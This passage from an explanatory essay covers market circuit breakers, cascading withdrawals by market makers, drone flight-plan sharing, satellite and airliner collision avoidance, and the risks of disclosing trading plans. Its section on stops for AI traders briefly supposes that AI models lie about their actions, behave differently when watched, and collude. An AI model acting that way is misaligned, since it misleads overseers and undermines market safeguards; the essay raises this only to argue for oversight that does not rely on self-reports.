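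The pauses also slowed the recovery. About 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising from their lows, according to Nadig's *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015). One exchange, NYSE Arca, limited how far a price could move when trading reopened. SEC staff found that this limit held back the rebound and may have caused further delays, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The exchanges also had no common procedure for reopening, which the ICI, a trade association for investment funds, thought might have added to the volatility.

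The disruption also affected options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. When trading in a fund pauses, trading in its options stops too. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that options on paused funds went longer without firm offers than options on other funds, even after allowing for the pauses.

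The same analysis compared three funds that track the S&P 500. In two of them, the spread, which is the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, was about six times its usual size. Trading in the third fund paused twice, and between the pauses its spread widened to more than 250 times the usual size. This doesn't prove that pausing made things worse, since the funds in most trouble are also the most likely to pause. When options on the third fund were trading, their spreads were similar to those for options on the other two, perhaps because options traders could use the other funds as a guide.

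The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker. The index fund SPY fell 7.8 per cent below Friday's close. The published index fell only 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent threshold for a halt, because it still used Friday's prices for shares that had not opened in New York. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since SPY had already risen above its opening price by 9:40.

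### Selling before the halt

People can also react to a stop before it happens. In the *magnet effect*, people who expect trading to halt may hurry to sell, and their selling can cause the halt.

Suppose the market is down 4 per cent, and trading halts if the fall reaches 5 per cent. Some investors need cash by the end of the day. If they spread their sales over the afternoon, the price hardly moves, but if they all sell at once, it falls another 1.5 points. When they expect no halt, they take their time and there is none. If they expect a halt, they rush to sell before it and so trigger it. Either forecast makes itself true, as in a bank run. With the threshold at 7 per cent, the rushed selling would take the fall only to 5.5 per cent, so expecting a halt would no longer cause one.

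China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a 5 per cent threshold in January 2016. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it stopped trading on two of its first four days and that the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts, on 4 and 7 January, failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment.

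The United States had an earlier problem with tight thresholds. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped after the Dow had lost 350 points, or 4.54 per cent. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports that some people at the time thought the low thresholds, set so close together, may have added to the selling.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model dislike being unable to sell if more bad news arrives during a halt. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer of them are willing to hold shares, so prices must fall further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the threshold for a halt, trading increased and large falls became more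 likely. Volatility also rose, and it rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts.

The MWCB Working Group drew the opposite conclusion from March 2020, when the 7 per cent halt took effect four times in ten days. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent and recovered without reaching the threshold. After each of the four halts, the index fell further, to a low between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but it never reached the next threshold of 13 per cent. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had suggested raising the first threshold to 10 per cent, citing China. The one member of the subcommittee who later joined the working group agreed that the 2020 data gave no reason to raise it.

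Neither side's evidence is strong. The magnet effect makes a halt more likely but not certain, so a few days on which the index stopped short of a threshold do little to refute it. Chen's data are hard to interpret because a market near the threshold has usually just had very bad news and would be volatile anyway. In the years those data cover, the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent or more on only five days, all in March 2020, so the observations closest to the threshold probably come largely from the same few days that the working group studied. The effect seems most plausible where thresholds are tight, as they were in China, and it remains unproven at 7 per cent.

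It is also unclear whether the 2020 halts helped. The working group thinks they calmed the market, because prices steadied after trading resumed. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so some of that steadying would have happened anyway. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before the halts, and that the market would probably have been fine without them.

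Two stops can also strengthen each other's pull on prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares during a market collapse. By one measure, a share's own price ceiling pulled its price six times as strongly when the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide circuit-breaker threshold.

Chen recommends setting thresholds according to a market's normal volatility, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as a fall in price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues on theoretical grounds for halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, and finds that this would weaken the magnet effect.

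### When every market maker has the same stop

Individual firms also commonly use volatility as a trigger, which can be dangerous when many use the same level. Suppose ten market makers trade in equal amounts, and volatility equals the pressure of incoming orders divided by the number still trading. On an ordinary day the pressure is 10, so prices typically move by 1 per cent an hour. A market maker may have a rule to withdraw when volatility passes 1.5 per cent, because its prices then go out of date too quickly.

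One day, news raises the pressure to 16. Before anyone withdraws, volatility is 1.6 per cent, which is enough to set off the rule.

| Market makers with the rule | Still trading | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0 | no market |

If only one market maker has the rule, it avoids losses and the others are barely affected. A reviewer who tested a single copy would have good reason to approve the rule, and might even insist on it. But if all ten have it, a modest rise in volatility closes the market.

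Varying the levels can limit withdrawals, but not when the pressure is high enough. Suppose the first market maker withdraws at 1.5 per cent, the second at 1.8, the third at 2.1 and so on. At a pressure of 16, only the first leaves, because volatility then rises to 1.78 per cent, just short of the next level. At 17, the first departure raises volatility to 1.89 per cent, so the second market maker leaves, then the third, and eventually all ten.

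Under a safer rule, each market maker halves the amount it offers and keeps the other half available. Even if all ten do this at a pressure of 16, volatility rises only to 3.2 per cent. The drawback is that each must keep trading in conditions where it would otherwise stop, and may lose money.

When everyone leaves a market, trading stops much as it does when an exchange halts it, but nobody knows when it will resume. A presidential commission on the 1987 crash used this argument to support planned halts, and warned against relying on the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" (quoted by the MWCB Working Group).

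### Stops for AI traders

In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets would need similar protection from AI agents, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She raised this as a question for research, along with whether markets are resilient enough and whether agents' own objectives could include public policy goals.

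Breeden also thought that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". Knight's router, for example, made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. She still insisted that a human must be responsible for the model, in remarks reported by Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). A person can take that responsibility without approving each trade by setting the agent's limits in advance and answering for the results.

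AI models have been compared to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If the comparison holds, a stop should not depend on an agent's account of its own behaviour. For a trading agent, the exchange's record of the agent's orders would be a better trigger.

In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected that description in April and pointed to its simulations of AI agents.

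By September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

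A single switch would not deal with all three of Hall's concerns. A halt triggered by falling prices could interrupt a spiral of selling, but colluding agents that kept prices steady would never set it off. A switch that stopped only AI agents could make a shortage of liquidity worse. If five of the ten market makers in the example were AI agents, stopping them would raise volatility from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. Stopping all trading would avoid that problem, but agents that could predict the halt might sell ahead of it.

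Stopping a program also does not undo the trades it has already made. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. A reviewer therefore needs to approve a plan for what happens after the stop, including who will cancel outstanding orders and how quickly anyone may close the remaining positions.

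## Letting planners and reviewers see each other's plans

A stop takes effect only once something has begun to go wrong. Operators of drones, satellites and airliners can often act earlier, because their automated systems exchange plans and follow a rule for which one gives way. Traders and shops have good reasons to keep their plans secret, which limits how far markets can copy these arrangements.

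### Drones that file their flights

In low airspace that controllers do not serve, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, leaves drone operators to keep their own flights apart. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes a network of automated systems that exchange data directly, without radio calls between pilots and controllers. Each operator connects through a service provider. The providers follow F3548, a technical standard from the standards organisation ASTM (2022), so operators with different providers can still take account of one another's flights. The FAA outlined the main steps in a presentation to industry, and the standard supplies the details:

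1. The operator chooses an area and a time slot.
2. Its provider turns these into an *operational intent*, which is one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, that the drone should stay inside.
3. The provider looks up in a shared index which other providers have flights nearby, and asks them for the details.
4. If a block overlaps another flight's block in both space and time, the flights conflict, and the operator changes the route or the time.
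5. The provider files the intent. The index accepts it only if the provider quotes the latest version code of every flight that might overlap.
6. During the flight, the provider tells the others if the drone strays from its blocks.

Without the version codes, two operators filing at nearly the same moment could both check, find the airspace empty and take off. The codes let the index reject the second filing until the second operator's provider has looked at the first. This avoids the problem of the two traffic services, which kept correcting their forecasts at the same time.

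When two flights of equal priority conflict, the operator that filed later has to replan. A flight with higher priority can take airspace that another operator has already booked. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* gives as examples a drone in trouble, emergency services and urgent medical deliveries. The European Union's 2021 regulation on "U-space", its name for airspace with such services, sets similar rules. A provider must authorise each flight before it starts, give precedence to operations such as policing and rescue, and otherwise process requests in the order they arrive. According to ASTM (2023), the guidance on these rules names F3548 as a possible way to comply.

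First come, first served is simple but favours whoever can plan furthest ahead. A company with a fixed daily route can file its plans days before one that delivers hot meals, and it loses little by booking more airspace than it needs. ASTM began work in 2023 on a revision that would cover negotiation and fairness.

By June 2026 the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing were exchanging flight plans around Dallas and Fort Worth, and their systems adjusted routes without contact between staff, Unmanned Airspace reported. These results came from the companies themselves. Seventeen service providers and operators had joined the FAA's evaluation by January.

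A filed plan is only a forecast, and the standard expects a drone to stay inside its blocks for about 95 per cent of the flight. If two neighbouring drones each stray 5 per cent of the time, independently, at least one of them is outside its blocks nearly 10 per cent of the time. After an earlier field test, FAA's *UFT Final Report* called for more work on monitoring how well flights keep to their plans overall, and on deciding when a provider is out of service. The second matters because other providers can't get flight details from a provider that isn't responding.

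### Satellites that might dodge the same way

Two satellites heading for a close approach can both move to avoid each other and still collide. If each operator independently chooses to go slightly higher or lower, with equal probability, they choose the same direction half the time. If both use the same software and it always moves the satellite higher, they go in the same direction every time. Tracking the satellites doesn't remove the danger, because a path calculated from past observations leaves out manoeuvres the operator has planned but not yet made.

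NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, signed in January 2021, has only one side manoeuvre to avoid a collision. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which can assess risks and manoeuvre automatically, move to avoid NASA's spacecraft, which hold their course.

NASA and SpaceX both send their predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, to a US military unit. SpaceX does so at least three times a day. The unit looks for close approaches about a week ahead, and SpaceX uploads the results to its satellites, which decide whether to move. If NASA needs to manoeuvre within 24 hours and the unit has not checked the manoeuvre, NASA contacts SpaceX, giving at least eight hours' warning where it can.

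The arrangement depends on Starlink satellites being able to move. Their automatic avoidance is not fully available just after launch, so NASA and SpaceX choose launch times that keep them clear of NASA's satellites. If a Starlink satellite later breaks down, SpaceX must promptly report it, and NASA may have to move its own satellite out of the way.

The agreement commits both sides only to "reasonable efforts". It can last ten years, until January 2031, but ends sooner if the parties finish their obligations or one gives 180 days' notice.

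NASA has made a similar agreement with another satellite company, AST & Science. Neither agreement settles who moves when a Starlink satellite comes close to one of AST's. If every pair of operators needed its own agreement, ten operators would need 45 and fifty would need 1,225. A common priority rule, like the one for drones, would remove the need for separate agreements, but every operator would have to accept it.

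### Aircraft that agree on opposite moves

Satellite operators usually have days to exchange plans, but two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute. Airliners therefore carry units that coordinate avoidance manoeuvres without waiting for a controller. The most common type is TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes it in detail.

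The unit queries nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to recalculate the time until the closest approach every second. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, it issues an *advisory*, which tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, the units on the two aircraft exchange their choices over a data link so that the manoeuvres are complementary. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This rule resolves the conflict without negotiation, but it doesn't consider which aircraft is better placed to climb.

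ACAS X, a newer generation of units, chooses its advisories by a different method. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes it as fully interoperable with existing TCAS units. Old and new units still coordinate, so airlines can replace their units one at a time.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was alone in charge of both and was also handling a late arrival on a second screen. The BFU reconstructed the last minute (times in UTC):

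| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both units warn of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew starts to descend; its unit advises a climb, and the Boeing's advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew starts to follow its unit |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
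| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit advises a steeper climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. Either plan alone would probably have prevented the collision. According to the BFU, the units' advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them, and the controller's order would have worked if the units had not reacted. The units had coordinated with each other, but neither received the controller's order, and the controller could not see the advisories.

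The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out that the unit's advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's manuals gave them reasons for either choice. One passage described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, and another prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory.

Doing the opposite of an advisory is much worse than ignoring it. At the usual rate of 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 625 feet in 25 seconds. If two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs while the other descends, as advised, they are 1,250 feet apart after 25 seconds. If one crew ignores its advisory and flies level, they are 625 feet apart, but if that crew does the opposite, both aircraft move in the same direction and stay at the same height.

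Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO adopted this rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The BFU also wanted the units to send their advisories to controllers automatically. The priority rule was the more important change, since it works even if the controller never learns of the advisory. A reviewer who can override an automated plan creates the same risk as the Zurich controller did, unless the other planners know about the override or everybody knows which instruction takes precedence.

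### Why it is harder in markets

All these systems define a conflict in a way that both sides can calculate, and the choice of responses is small. Share trading differs in almost every respect:

| | Drones | Satellites | Airliners | Share trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a conflict | Overlapping blocks of airspace and time | A predicted close approach | Too little time to the closest approach | No agreed measure |
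| Possible responses | New route or time | Small change of orbit | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Any order at any price |
| Who gives way | The later or less urgent flight | Starlink, for NASA | In a tie, the higher number | Nobody |
| Gain from the other's mistake | None | None | None | Often a profit |

The last row matters most. Once two pilots know which of them will climb and which will descend, neither wants to do anything else, so the shared plan is an equilibrium. But if Holmes announced that he would get off at Canterbury, Moriarty would wait for him there, and Holmes would want to change his plan.

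Drone companies that compete for customers can still share flight plans, since none of them gains from a crash, and they can keep their prices and customer lists private. The flight plans do reveal some business information, because a rival could count a company's flights and see which districts it serves.

Drone operators also have a reason to file honestly, since a false plan puts their own aircraft at risk. Traders, however, can profit from false plans. An exchange's order book already shows some of what traders intend to do, and spoofers exploit this by placing orders they intend to cancel.

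### Revealing a plan to sell

Revealing a trading plan can make it more expensive to carry out. The fund that wanted to sell a million shares in ten lots of 100,000 incurred costs of $275,000, because each lot pushed the price down by 10 cents and half of each drop remained. If another trader had learned of the plan and sold 100,000 borrowed shares first, at an average of $49.95, each of the fund's lots would have started 5 cents lower, with the first at $49.95 instead of $50. The fund's costs would have risen to $325,000. The price after the last lot would have been $49.45, and the trader could have bought back the shares at an average of about $49.50, making $45,000.

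However, announcing a sale in advance, which economists call *sunshine trading*, can also help the seller. Buyers offer less when they suspect that a large seller knows bad news. They may offer more if they believe that the fund just needs cash and they have time to arrange the money. Stock exchanges do something similar before the auction that ends the day. They publish the gap between buy and sell orders, and which side is larger, without naming anyone. This attracts traders to the smaller side.

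The fund that sold E-mini contracts in May 2010 might have found more buyers if it had announced its sale that morning. But other traders, already nervous, might have sold ahead of it. The stronger effect depends on how many buyers are available and whether they believe the seller, so requiring all traders to publish their plans would help some sellers and harm others.

### Revealing a plan to cut prices

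Publishing future prices has a clearer danger, because it can remove a seller's incentive to undercut its rival. In the linear example of two sellers, either could raise its daily profit from 0.192 to 0.256 by secretly undercutting the other. If both must file price changes a day ahead, the other seller sees the cut coming and lowers its own price to 0.40 in time. The first seller can then earn at most 0.144, so undercutting doesn't pay even for a seller that cares only about today's profit.

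In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight US airlines and the company that distributed their fares, alleging that they used advance announcements of fare changes to negotiate increases with one another. An airline could announce an increase and, if the others did not match it, withdraw it before selling any tickets at the new fare. The airlines settled and agreed to stop most advance announcements. The restrictions on RealPage's use of landlords' private data address a related problem.

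A conflict detector for prices would make this worse, because it would have to treat undercutting as a conflict. Shops that avoid undercutting each other harm their customers, whereas drones can avoid each other's airspace without harming anyone.

### Telling only a reviewer or regulator

Confidential disclosure could give a reviewer some of the benefits of shared plans without helping rivals. The most basic form is an identifier showing which system took an action. Since 2018, trading firms in the European Union have had to label orders with a code for the algorithm responsible. But each firm assigns its own codes, so an investigator can't use them to count how many firms run the same purchased program.

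Identifiers for AI agents are newer. In October 2025 the payment company Visa introduced a scheme in which shopping agents sign their requests, so that a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown program. When the three agents rewriting one program on a shared machine found their work undone, a similar signature could have shown them that a colleague had done it, not an intruder.

A signature identifies the agent but doesn't reveal its instructions or its next move. If the signature also names the underlying model, a regulator could measure how much trading depends on that model. Rivals should probably not see the model's name, since a pricing agent might learn from it which competitors were likely to match its price.

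A register lists the systems in use. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness but not those used for share trading or ordinary retail pricing. Since 2022 China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion. Neither register records how much of a market each system controls. A reviewer would need that figure to tell whether a plan was nearing the share of users at which price swings start to grow.

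Regulators have more experience with pooled data on positions. In American futures markets, brokers report large customers' positions to the CFTC every day. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 showed the danger of seeing only part of a firm's position. Several banks had each financed its large bets on the same few shares, and none could see the total. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

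Position data would reveal less about the ten funds with approved plans to sell. A regulator could see how much they might sell in total, but not at what price each would sell. Daily reports would also arrive too late to stop a crash as fast as the one in 2010.

### What a regulator's answer gives away

The regulator could ask for the triggers too, and work out in advance which price falls would make all ten funds sell. But the funds would have to update their triggers with the regulator whenever they changed their plans, and some trained programs have no fixed trigger to report.

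By acting on the result, the regulator could reveal the plans that the disclosure was meant to protect. Suppose it rejects any trigger within half a percentage point of another fund's. A fund that proposes 4.0 per cent and is rejected learns that another fund plans to sell between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent. By proposing other values, it could work out roughly where all the other funds will sell, and then sell just before them. The regulator could limit how often each fund may propose a trigger, but several funds could still pool their answers.

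The regulator can avoid this leak by setting the same limit on how strongly each fund may respond to a fall, because it then has to announce only the limit and how many funds may take part. It can still use the funds' confidential reports to check that each fund keeps to the limit.
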